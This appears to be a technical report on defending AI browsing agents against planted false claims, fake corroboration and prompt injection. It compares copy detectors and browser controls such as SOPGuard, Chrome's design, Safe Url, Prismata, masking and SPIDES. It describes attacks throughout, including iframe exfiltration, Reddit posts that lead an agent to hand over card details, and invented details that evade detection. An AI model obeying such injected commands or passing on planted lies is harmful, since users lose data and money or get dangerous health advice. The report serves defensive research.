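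Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons. A technique called MinHash avoids this by giving each article a short fingerprint. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each article. Any shingle found in either article is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two articles have the same minimum if that shingle appears in both, and the probability of this is their Jaccard similarity. The researchers repeated the step in 64 different ways and used the share of minimums that matched to estimate the similarity.

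The software then used locality-sensitive hashing to find articles whose fingerprints partly matched, and compared only those. It linked two articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6. If A was linked to B and B to C, all three went into the same cluster. This could group articles that had little in common, but 98% of the articles in clusters of three or more were direct near-copies of the earliest one in their cluster.

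To measure recall, the share of real copies that the detector finds, the researchers made copies of 200 articles. They edited one set as a newspaper might edit agency material, removing the credit, the opening line and the last 30% of the text. The detector linked 92% of these to their originals. They then had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each paraphrase all 200 articles, and the detector found none of the 600 paraphrases.

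### Finding rewrites by their names and figures

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names, dates and numbers, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to bring in new ones. The researchers' second detector uses this difference. Let E(*x*) be the set of names, places, dates, amounts and quotations in article *x*. The entity novelty of a later report *r*, compared with an earlier report *o*, is

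N(*r* | *o*) = |E(*r*) \ E(*o*)| / |E(*r*)|.

The detector calculates the fraction of items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one. It treats the later report as a copy if this fraction is below 0.4.

Suppose an article about a wristband mentions the brand, a Dr Lin, Shanghai and a trial with 2,000 users. A rewrite keeps all four items and adds "Tuesday". One of its five items is new, so its novelty is 0.2 and the detector flags it as a copy. A reviewer who bought the wristband mentions the brand, Shanghai, a shop in Leeds, a price, a pharmacist's name and a three-week test. Four of these six items are new, so the novelty is 0.67 and the detector counts the review as a separate report. But if the rewriter keeps the four items and invents three more, the novelty is 3/7, or 0.43, and the detector also counts the copy as a separate report.

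| Type of later article | Share flagged as copies |
|---|---|
| Rewrites by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrites by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrites by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Journalists' articles based on the same source | 17% |
| Independent reports of the same event | 1% |

*Results of the entity-novelty test. The last two rows come from 63 and 100 pairs of articles, which two of the researchers labelled by hand.*

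The test recognised few of the journalists' articles because reporters working from a press release or agency story usually add names and figures. The test would therefore miss many shared origins in ordinary news. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would catch 30% of the journalists' articles, but it would also flag five of the 100 independent reports, up from one.

The test can also merge reports that contradict each other, because it does not compare what articles say about the names they contain. It treats "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as the same.

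### Removing copies and counting clusters

A developer could use these clusters to enforce a simple rule, accepting a claim once it appears in two of them. Even with a detector that finds 92% of copies, this rule is easy to beat. If an attacker publishes ten copies of a lie and the detector judges each one separately, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57.

If a copy goes undetected, it looks like a second source, and the rule accepts the lie. The chance that at least one copy goes undetected is 22% with three copies and 81% with twenty, so the attacker gains by publishing more. In the researchers' simulation of a stream of news, the rule accepted 57% of copied lies, which matches the formula. It accepted only half of the true claims, because they had assumed that half of the true claims had only one source each.

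The formula assumes that misses are independent, which may be too pessimistic. phi4 generated ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the entity-novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, about nine of the 20 groups would have contained at least one. Only three did, because rewrites of some articles were much harder to catch than rewrites of others.

The researchers had more success when they kept the judge but showed it only the earliest report from each cluster. They tested this by inserting the sentences making each claim into 15,084 real news articles. Some lies appeared in real reprints, some in phi4's rewrites, and some in pairs of independent articles, which stood in for colluding sources.

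| Claims | phi4: all reports → one per cluster | Llama 3.2: all reports → one per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| Lies from colluding sources | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True claims | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

*Share of claims that each judge accepted, using both detectors.*

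The figures for reprints are too favourable, because the researchers chose those reprints with the same text detector they were testing. The rewrites are a fairer test, though they all came from 20 original articles. The judges read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, whereas a browsing agent would read the whole page.

The defence reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. For Llama 3.2, this was almost a third of the true claims it would otherwise have accepted. It relies so heavily on repetition that it stops accepting many true reports once their copies are removed. When the lies came from colluding sources, the defence removed none of them but still removed true claims, so the share of lies among everything Llama 3.2 accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

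Removing copies helps much less when the judge accepts the first report it reads. In the earlier simulation, it reduced the share of copied lies that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 75% to only 65%.

The detectors failed against collusion because of how the test was designed. The colluding lies appeared in articles that the researchers had already labelled as independent, so there was no copying to find. Pages written by one marketer might be easier to link, for example if they cite the same imaginary expert. But a careful marketer can avoid such slips, and the parallel pages that worked so well in SearchGEO do avoid them. The researchers suggest looking beyond the text, at who owns the outlets and when they published, which are similar to the clues that exposed the Pravda network.

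### Inferring a shared origin from shared errors

Database researchers worked out how strongly shared mistakes indicate copying well before language models existed. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about everyone. Another is wrong about three of the five, and two more copy from it, so a majority vote gets three employers wrong. The copying is detectable because these three sources share errors, while the other two agree only on correct answers.

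Agreement on a correct answer is weak evidence of copying, since two careful sources will often both be right. Agreement on the same wrong answer is much stronger evidence, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Let ε be the chance that a source makes an error when working alone, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the share of its answers that a copier copies. In Dong and colleagues' formula, each observation multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other by the following factor.

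| The two sources give | Factor | With ε = 0.2, *n* = 100, *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | *c*/(1 − ε) + 1 − *c* | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | *cn*/ε + 1 − *c* | 400 |
| Different answers | 1 − *c* | 0.2 |

If the odds of copying start at 1 to 9, one shared error raises them to about 44 to 1. The size of the increase depends heavily on how many wrong answers are plausible. If there are only five, a shared error multiplies the odds by about 20.

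By this reasoning, pages that cite the same invented study very probably share an origin, which may be only a chatbot that their writers all used. Together they count as at most one source for the claim.

In *Data Fusion* (2015), the same three researchers tested a later version of the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A majority vote among the shops was right for 71%. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings as well raised it to 89%. Shops that many others copied were not especially reliable. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books.

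The method has to identify false answers and copied sources at the same time. It starts by treating all sources as equally accurate, estimates which of them copied, uses this to choose the likeliest answers, and then re-estimates each source's accuracy, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. The researchers warn that it must account for copying from the first round onward. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the first vote, the method treats its errors as correct, and the copying becomes hard to detect.

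An attacker can create the same problem on the web. If every page about an invented wristband repeats the same false specifications, the method has no competing answers and treats the specifications as true. Each match then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. The method also had far more data from the bookshops, with an average of 28 books each. A planted review may contain only three or four facts that an agent can check.

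The 2009 formula compares only two sources at a time, so more complicated copying can also cause trouble. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes cases in which several sources copy from one, or a source copies from another copier. The formula can still detect these cases when the sources share many errors, but it cannot show which source came first.

Careful colluders need to share only one false statement, that the product works. An agent cannot count this statement as a shared error, because the user wants to know whether it is true.

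## Browser controls on which sites an agent may read and act on

A developer who cannot stop an agent from accepting a planted claim can still limit what the agent does as a result. Browser makers and researchers have built controls over which sites an agent may read, where it may click and type, and when it must ask the user. Nearly all of these controls target instruction injection, where a command on a web page makes the agent steal data or misuse an account. They work less well against a page that contains false claims but no commands.

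### Why an agent weakens the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script on one origin from reading pages or stored data that belong to another. It applies even if a malicious page displays a bank's page inside itself using an iframe. The policy does not restrict the user, who can copy a number from one site and paste it into another.

Like a user, an agent can copy and paste between sites, but it decides what to copy after reading text by outsiders. It also collects text from several sites in one context, so a command on one site can affect what it does with data from another. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers (browsers equipped with an AI agent) for this problem, reporting the results in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In their attack, the user opens the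 attacker's page, which contains an iframe showing a sensitive page from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. The attacker's page also contains a command to include the iframe's contents and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents the access the attack requires, but the researchers did not complete the attack on them. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had fewer powers and stronger protection. The attack also requires the sensitive page to allow other sites to embed it, which rules out some targets. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in the exposed browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injected commands.

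*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 report by the security company Trail of Bits, divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits, and the wider internet. Data can cross between these zones in four risky ways. Outside text can enter the conversation, and so can private data from a site where the user is logged in. The agent can also use the conversation's contents to change the user's accounts or browsing history, or send those contents to the internet.

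An attacker can plant a false belief just by getting the agent to take in a text, whereas stealing private data from another site requires the agent to take in a command, read the data and send it out. Controls on reading private data or sending it out therefore don't prevent an attacker from planting a false belief. Trail of Bits used a planted document to get an agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, though the document worked partly by commanding the agent to rely on a fictitious "company context" before any outside source.

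The company proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents by keeping a list of the origins whose content is in the conversation. The agent may send requests anywhere while the list is empty, and only to the listed origin when there is one. If there is more than one, it may send none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. A web search counts as several origins, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

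Applied strictly, this rule would make it very hard for an agent to check a claim. After one search, the agent could not open any results or search again, so it would have to answer from the snippets.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a milder version called SOPGuard. It attaches an origin label to whatever the agent reads and copies the label to anything the agent writes from it. If the agent is about to enter that text on a page with a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user first. On the researchers' own benchmark, SOPGuard removed every violation of the policy and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

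However, whether an action crosses origins is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran SOPGuard on a task in which the agent had to carry a product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the user had requested this transfer. In one of their attacks, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Because the copying stayed within one origin, SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

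### Chrome's controls, step by step

Google launched auto browse, an agent for Chrome, in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). It was for paying subscribers in the United States (Google, *The new era of browsing*). Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) had described the security design the month before.

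A planning model reads the pages, which contain text written by outsiders, and proposes each step. Google assumes that a command in that text could mislead the model, so it adds checks that do not read web pages.

When the planner wants to use a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The agent may only read admitted origins in the read-only set, but may also click and type on those in the read-writable set. For example, an agent buying ingredients for a recipe might read the recipe site and fill a basket on the supermarket's site. If a page contains an iframe from an origin in neither set, such as an unrelated advertisement, Chrome does not show it to the model. Chrome also vets a new origin when a page redirects the agent there. If the model generates an address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because a made-up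 one could carry private data.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web text, so a command on a page cannot reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner must try something else, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

As a last check, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also meant to ask permission before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, or to leave that step to the user. A classifier also checks every page the agent sees for injected commands.

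The first version tracked only the read-writable set, so its origin sets did not limit what the agent could read. Parker said Google would adjust the gate after seeing how it affected people's tasks. Google Cloud also lists the critic and the limit on origins among auto browse's protections.

Even the full design would probably admit a planted page. The gate checks relevance, and a page praising a blood-sugar wristband is relevant to someone shopping for one. A developer might instead show the agent a notice about a new domain at that point, but neither the gate nor the notice reveals who is behind the site. Because the critic is isolated, it can check whether buying a wristband matches the user's request, but not whether the reason for choosing this one is true.

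### OpenAI's check on links

Before an agent opens a link, OpenAI checks the exact address. An attacker can steal data by getting the agent to open an address that contains the user's email or name, since the site that receives the request can record the whole address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a web index built by software that has no access to users' conversations. If an address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain a secret from the user's conversation, so the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or get the user's approval to open the link.

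OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it too weak, because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, and too strict, because people visit many sites that no list would cover. Trail of Bits found another weakness in such lists when it extracted data by having an agent look up invented subdomains of Wikipedia, which the agent's software allowed. Requiring an exact match against an index would presumably have stopped this.

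Checking whether a page is in OpenAI's index does little against a planted claim. An agent usually finds pages through a search engine, so they are already public and probably in the index too. A page published that morning might be missing, whether or not it is honest. OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the check, called Safe Url, also covers page visits in Atlas and searches in Deep Research. It argues that the most effective injections now resemble the tricks swindlers use on people, so detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds, which the company caps because customers will sometimes fool the worker. A cap is a sensible way to limit losses from a purchase, but it has no equivalent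 for a false answer on the user's screen.

### Labelling the parts of a page

A shop's page can contain the shop's own buttons, customers' reviews and another company's advertisements. Three research designs from 2026 therefore label parts of a page instead of whole sites.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to label each part of a web page as coming from the site's developer, a user, an outside seller or another external party. A planted review could mislead a model that read the whole page, so Prismata works through the page's structure from the outside inwards. If a heading such as "Reviews" shows that users wrote a section, Prismata labels everything in that section as user-written before the model reads any of it. Prismata also checks whether the agent's task requires each button or field, using only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it.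 It then removes outsiders' text that the task doesn't need, makes the rest of their text read-only and disables unneeded buttons.

The researchers examined 90,408 pieces of content written by outsiders to see whether real pages give enough clues about who wrote what. Only 94 contained a clickable control or field with no earlier sign of who wrote the piece.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) describes a defence that hides outsiders' text from the agent. The site's owner marks all content they cannot vouch for, and software replaces it with placeholders such as "review 3". If the agent needs something from a review, it questions a second, quarantined model, which reads the hidden text but can reply only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can corrupt the answer but cannot put a command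 in it. Where owners have not marked their pages, a language model can identify the untrusted parts from the page's structure, with all the text removed. In tests, it missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 6% on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects.

SPIDES also hides text but lets the agent reveal it, which can limit what the agent may then do without approval. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label each part of a page by whether they vouch for it and who may see it. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted. The agent can have a quarantined model process the hidden text, or it can read the text itself. Once the agent has read untrusted text, SPIDES treats all the agent's later actions as possibly influenced by it. The agent then needs approval to click or submit anything on a trusted site,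 where the user may have an account, and to send private data to a site that is not authorised to receive it.

| Design | Attack success, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata | 85.5% → 0.7% | 29.9% → 26.6% | Model requests took 2.5 times as long in total; cost rose 47% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 17% → 0% | Little or no loss on ten purpose-built sites | Cost rose to 1.05–1.84 times |
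| SPIDES | 57–96% → 0% | 58–91% → 67–86% | Cost rose from $0.17–0.66 to $0.37–1.42 per task |

*Each design faced different attacks and tasks, so the rows are not comparable. Ranges for SPIDES cover five models. Its figures without a defence, and Prismata's multiples, are calculated from results in the papers.*

In a run of 20 tasks, requests to the models took about 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 4,130 with it. Prismata sends many requests at once, so the user's wait may grow by less than the total request time. The attacks were pop-ups designed to get the agent to click. The agent, based on GPT-5.4-mini, failed most ordinary tasks with or without Prismata.

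SPIDES completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent on three models. The range in the table rises at the bottom because of Claude Opus 5.5. Its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks that contained credentials or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material from the main model.

### What masking removes

In the WARP experiment, masking would have kept the sentence about the fictitious restaurant Sol Azteca out of the agent's context, but it would also have hidden every genuine tip in the same Reddit thread.

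How much it hinders the agent therefore depends heavily on the task. The agent can easily count how many reviews are positive, but a user who asks what owners dislike about a wristband wants an answer in words. The agent could only guess at complaints and ask about them one at a time, and it may ask at most five questions about each hidden element. On GitLab, agents gave up on four of 41 types of task because those tasks required names, email addresses or file contents from masked text. The agents recovered the lost performance when the researchers let the quarantined model reply in words, with the user approving each reply.

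Zverev and colleagues found a larger loss on their own set of 56 tasks. An agent with masking completed about 43% to 68% of them, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 91% for an undefended agent. The loss is probably larger because the later set contains more tasks that need hidden text in the answer. Rivalry is an unlikely explanation, since the two papers share a lead author.

Masking also limits the effect of one malicious review on the others. If a review contains an order to report every review of the product as positive, the order can affect only the answer about that review, because the quarantined model reads each review in a separate session. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to control a substantial share of the reviews to change the overall result. Manufacturing corroboration gives an attacker that control, since twenty fake reviews would give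 the agent twenty favourable answers.

The short answers also hide evidence of copying from the agent. An agent that receives "yes" three times cannot see that all three reviews cite the same nonexistent study or share a phrase. A developer could solve this by running copy-detection software on the hidden text before the agent asks about it, since the detectors in the news-copying study work without the agent reading anything. None of the three designs includes this step.

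### False data instead of commands

Six of the 56 attacks in the SPIDES experiments planted false versions of data the agent needed for its task, instead of commands. These six are the closest test of how the three designs handle a false claim.

| Defence | Success of attacks with false data |
|---|---|
| None | 40–80% |
| SOPGuard | 30–50% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 43–63% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

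*Ranges across five models, from Zverev and colleagues. Each model faced six attacks five times.*

In the same experiments, masking blocked all 50 attacks that used commands but did poorly against false data. The restricted channel lets a false "yes" through as easily as a true one.

SPIDES did better because it made the agent ask for approval after using untrusted text, but the researchers simulated the person who approved. For attacks with false data, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the attacker's text had influenced each action, and refused the request if it had. A real user does not know which text came from an attacker. The 0% therefore shows that SPIDES asks for approval at the right moments, but not that people would decide correctly. It averaged 1.84 requests per completed ordinary task, and people who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them.

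A variant of masking that never showed outsiders' text to the main agent also scored 0%, without asking anyone. This would keep a false review from influencing a choice, but it would hide genuine reviews too, so the agent could fail at tasks where the right action depended on the hidden text.

### Three sites, one lie and no command

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a wristband that measures blood sugar and order it from a shop where they have an account. The agent finds a health institute's site, a gadget-news site and an owners' forum, each on its own domain. All three carry the false claim that one wristband is as accurate as a finger-prick test, but none contains instructions to the agent. One marketer runs all three sites and sells the wristband through the shop.

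| Control | The false claim | The purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | Reaches the agent | Goes ahead, because no script reads across sites |
| Trail of Bits' proposed rule | Reaches the agent in the search results | Blocked, as any purchase after a search would be |
| SOPGuard | Reaches the agent | Needs approval when the agent types the wristband's name into the shop's page |
| Chrome's design | Reaches the agent, because the sites are relevant | Matches the user's goal, so it needs only the usual confirmation |
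| OpenAI's link check | Reaches the agent if the index contains the pages | Outside the scope of the check |
| Prismata | Reaches the agent, because the task requires product information | Goes ahead, because the task requires the shop's buttons |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Reaches the agent, because the marketer has no reason to mark it | Goes ahead |
| SPIDES | Hidden until the agent reveals it or has it summarised | Needs approval |

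*The outcomes are inferences from the published designs, none of which has been tested on this example.*

Prismata and Untrusted Content Masking both assume that the site's owner is honest, so neither guarantees protection against the marketer's own articles. Villa and colleagues also explicitly exclude fake reviews that sway a choice between products, which they consider a problem for the platforms' moderators.

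The controls would be more useful if the lie led the agent to give away private data. The fake institute might say that the wristband works only for people who have registered their medical history. The agent could then fetch the history from the user's health portal and start filling in the institute's form. SOPGuard would ask for approval because the data came from another origin, and SPIDES would ask because the institute is not authorised to receive it. If the health portal was on Chrome's list of sensitive sites, Chrome would ask before the agent opened it. Chrome's critic could also reject the form as unnecessary for buying a wristband. Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, so it might also catch the transfer. These checks can work whether the agent is obeying a command or has been deceived, because they depend on where the data is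 going.

If the user had asked only for a recommendation, the agent would have read the three sites and written an answer, and the controls would have had no harmful action to stop. SPIDES explicitly allows a quarantined model's output to go to the user, so an agent could pass on the claim without ever reading it. A person with diabetes who relied on the wristband instead of a glucose meter could be seriously harmed without the agent clicking on anything.

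A list of trusted sites would keep out the marketer's three domains. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using such a list for masking, with weaker defences as a fallback elsewhere, and cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic. But a specialist who tests glucose monitors may well publish on a small site that isn't on the list, and an agent limited to the list would miss the person best placed to show that the marketer's claim is false.

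The user's last chance to stop the purchase is when the agent asks for confirmation, but the user delegated the research and has only the agent's account of it. A request to approve a wristband at a certain price looks like the result the user asked for. SPIDES records enough to include a warning that the choice may rest on text from sites the user has not listed as trusted. This would be more informative, but the same warning would appear if the text came from three honest reviewers who had tested the wristband.

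## Flagging each move to a new domain

Browser controls limit where an agent sends data and what it clicks, but they don't help it judge whether three agreeing pages have one author. To help with that, a developer could try a lighter measure, a flag that tells the agent whenever it reads something from a registrable domain new to the session. This might prompt the agent to ask who is behind the page before counting it as a separate source. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a flag against manufactured corroboration, so the case for this proposal rests on related experiments and some arithmetic.

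The experiment closest to this defence is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and had agents carry out ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. A one-sentence warning in the user's request cut the share of runs in which an agent fell for the scam by 24 percentage points. But every run began with the agent already on the scam site, so the agents got no notice of a move between domains. There was also no second site backing up the first.

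### How the flag would work

These steps would run in the browser or in the software around the model, not in the model itself.

```
for each item of outside text that the agent is about to read:
    # an item is a page, one search result or an embedded frame
    route   = every address from the first link to the final page
    site    = registrable domain of the last address in route
    arrival = search result, page link, redirect, user or agent

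    if site is not in sites_seen:
        attach a note to the item, outside its text:
            "New domain: SITE. Reached from PREVIOUS_SITE by ARRIVAL."
        add site to sites_seen

    save the item, route, site, arrival and time in a log

for each claim that the agent takes from an item:
    add the item to the claim's list of pages
    update the claim's earliest known source
```

The loop covers search results because an agent can read text from ten domains in one search. The agents Chen and colleagues tested in SearchGEO read search results without opening pages, so a flag that fired only when a page loaded would never have fired in their experiment.

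To find the registrable domain, the software finds the longest ending in the Public Suffix List that matches the address and adds the one part to its left. For news.bbc.co.uk the ending is co.uk, so the registrable domain is bbc.co.uk. Software that kept only the last two parts would get co.uk and treat every co.uk address as one site. Comparing origins instead could cause a needless flag when a site moved the agent from www.example.com to example.com.

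The arrival is "user" if the user supplied the address, "agent" if the model composed it, and "redirect" if a page forwarded the agent without a click. The steps flag only the first visit to each domain. An agent that opens five search results, returning to its search page between them, makes nine cross-domain transitions but meets only five new domains. Flagging the four returns to the search page would give it no new information.

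The note must be kept separate from the page's text, because otherwise a page could display a fake one. In a demonstration, ClawTrap, a project that stages attacks on agents, placed a fake security alert inside a genuine Google page. GPT-5.4 and two other models identified it as suspicious, but the small GPT-5-nano did not. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a design in which the browser labels content with its source, so that a page cannot forge the label. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), which studies agents on Android phones, likewise argues that a statement about a source needs authentication and that an unverified hint from the model is not enough.

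Even a protected note contains some of the attacker's text, because the attacker chose the domain name. A name like independent-glucose-lab.example would put a false description in a note that the model is told to trust.

The second loop builds the record of claims. *AGATE* (2026) offers a model for part of it, in which software registers each piece of content with its source, channel and session, and keeps files the agent wrote separate from outside material. A record of claims needs the same separation, or an agent that rereads its own notes could count them as another source.

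Suppose an institute, a gadget-news site and a forum all carry the claim that a wristband is as accurate as a finger-prick test. If the news article links to the institute, the record lists the institute's page as the earliest known source for both. If the forum post has no link and shares no wording with the others, its entry reads "unknown". Copy-detection software could fill some of these gaps, but publication dates are weak evidence of which page came first because each site's owner sets them. If the sources collude, most entries would stay "unknown", but this is still useful because it stops the agent from treating the absence of a known link as proof of independence.

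### Where the address misleads

Many unrelated people can publish under one registrable domain. The Public Suffix List separates the customers of github.io, but not the users of most platforms. Wang and colleagues mention an attacker who creates a Google Form and controls everything on it. The form sits on google.com, so an agent that had already opened another page on that domain would get no flag. Software could treat each form, account or forum as a separate site, but somebody would have to maintain rules for every large platform, and one person can hold several accounts.

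Signing in often takes an agent to another domain and back, for example when a shop relies on a separate identity provider to check who the user is. The software would flag the move to the provider, although the agent's sources have not changed. It could omit the flag when it recognises the provider and the agent returns to the same shop. It should still log the visit, since fake login pages are a common way to steal passwords.

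Shortened links hide their destination. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) describes links on Facebook and Twitter that carry the social network's own domain but lead to other sites. The browser's security rules stopped the extension from following some of them. An agent's software controls the whole browser and can wait for the final address before writing the note. It should not follow links just to see where they go, because each request visits the site and the address may contain private data.

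Some redirects happen only after a page has loaded. Wu and colleagues document a case from 2026 in which the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels led to a page that, about a second later, sent visitors to a fake shop on another domain. The shop used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. Software that recorded the address only when the first page opened would attribute the shop to the wrong domain, so the software has to record the address again whenever it changes.

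One organisation may also use several domains. BBC.co.uk can send American visitors to BBC.com, which would trigger the flag even though the publisher is the same. A list of known company groups would fix this for the BBC, but it would not show that three sites belong to one marketer who hides the connection.

Common control can be hard to spot even in technical records. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) examined how an agent could confirm where a software package comes from. A package registry names the code repository, a signed record describes how the package was built, and the repository refers back to the package. These three sources are less independent than they look. GitHub's own service produces the build record, and the back-reference is part of the repository, so an attacker who takes over the repository can forge both.

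### From a Reddit post to a fake shop

The best case for the flag comes from an attack that moves an agent from a popular site to one the attacker owns. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) carried out several such attacks in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They invented a refrigerator with AI features and built a website for it on a newly registered domain. The site asked visitors to fill in a form, including credit card details, to get the technical specifications. Posts on Reddit linked to the site and told agents that they had to go there to fulfil the user's request.

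Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave away the card details in all ten trials in which it arrived from a Reddit post, but refused in all ten trials in which the researchers gave it the link directly. In another version of the attack, the agent downloaded and ran a program from a deliberately suspicious site in all ten trials. The researchers also attacked another agent, MultiOn, but the product went offline before they could record success rates.

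Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the Reddit and direct-link trials to the agent's trust in established platforms. But the Reddit post also contained a command, and the bare link did not. The agent might have obeyed that command on any site. Posting the same text on an unknown forum would have separated the two explanations. The agent is also an early one, and developers have since trained models to resist commands in web pages.

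In this attack, a flag would appear when the agent left Reddit, just before it reached a form for entering a card number. The flag would record that the agent had reached an unfamiliar domain through a link in a post. Flagging only that the domain was new would help little, because the site was just as new in the direct-link trials, where the agent refused. Recording how the agent arrived is more useful because it shows that a stranger chose the destination rather than the user.

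The researchers recommend that agents ask the user before opening a new domain, along with lists of trusted sites and checks on redirects. Their attack injected instructions to steal data, and browser controls that restrict origins could also block it. The attack shows where flagging a new domain might prevent a harmful action, but not whether flagging would help an agent recognise false agreement.

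### The same flag for honest and faked agreement

Whether the flag fires depends on where people publish, not on who they are.

| What the agent reads | Who is behind it | New domains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on three sites | Three people who tested the product | 3 |
| Reviews on three sites | One marketer | 3 |
| Three posts on one forum | Three owners of the product | 1 |
| Three posts on one forum | One marketer with three accounts | 1 |
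| One agency report in two newspapers | One reporter | 2 |

*Constructed examples. The forum counts as one new domain if the agent has not visited it before.*

Three posts by genuine owners even produce fewer flags than one agency report that two newspapers print, although they contain more independent evidence.

The note might also make the false agreement more convincing by drawing attention to the number of sites, since the number of outlets strongly affected Llama 3.2 in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. This is an inference, because that experiment tested outlet names rather than domain notes, and a note that falsely called copies independent did not make any model significantly more trusting.

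The note could reduce this risk by adding that a different domain does not imply a different author. However, that is true of every site, honest or not, so the addition could lower the agent's trust in all of them without helping it tell them apart.

### Log, note, check or request

The developer also has to decide what each flag triggers. The simplest choice is a silent log, which neither the model nor the user sees during the task. It adds no steps and causes no false rejections, but it can't improve the answer. A user who doubts a recommendation could later use the log to trace how the agent reached each page, and a developer who compared logs from many sessions might notice that three little-known domains always appear together. That comparison would require collecting people's browsing records, which many users would reasonably refuse.

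A note to the model could change the answer, but its effect probably depends on what the agent is asked to do. The successful warning in ScamWorld named a danger and gave an instruction: "Note: some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details." When Wu and colleagues instead told agents that their payments were real and irreversible, the share of runs in which agents fell for the scam dropped by only one percentage point. Hiding the site's address also made little difference, and only 3.2% of the responses that detected a scam cited the address alone. Because agents pay so little attention to the address, a note that repeats it may have little effect.

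Noticing a problem doesn't always stop an agent either. In 220 of the 492 runs in which agents fell for a scam, they had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One questioned a deposit to a private owner and then paid it. When agents gave a reason for continuing, they usually cited the user's request, sometimes treating a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. A thoughtful remark about domains therefore doesn't show that the flag worked, and developers have to measure what the agent recommends or does afterwards.

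A forced check would go further, requiring the agent to investigate each new domain before using its claims. Agents rarely do this unprompted. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash had explicit permission to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, instead of being given a task, the six models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had fooled them during a task. They wrongly called between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites scams, depending on the model.

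This is encouraging for a check on shops and payment pages. It is weaker evidence for a check on agreement, because the researchers gave every scam site a telling sign, such as an impossible return on an investment, and a planted review need not have one. The checks would also add many steps. If a session covers eight new domains and each check takes one search and one page, the agent needs 16 extra steps. The pages opened for these checks are often on new domains too, so the developer must exempt them or the checks will never end. In a data void, the search may return more of the attacker's pages.

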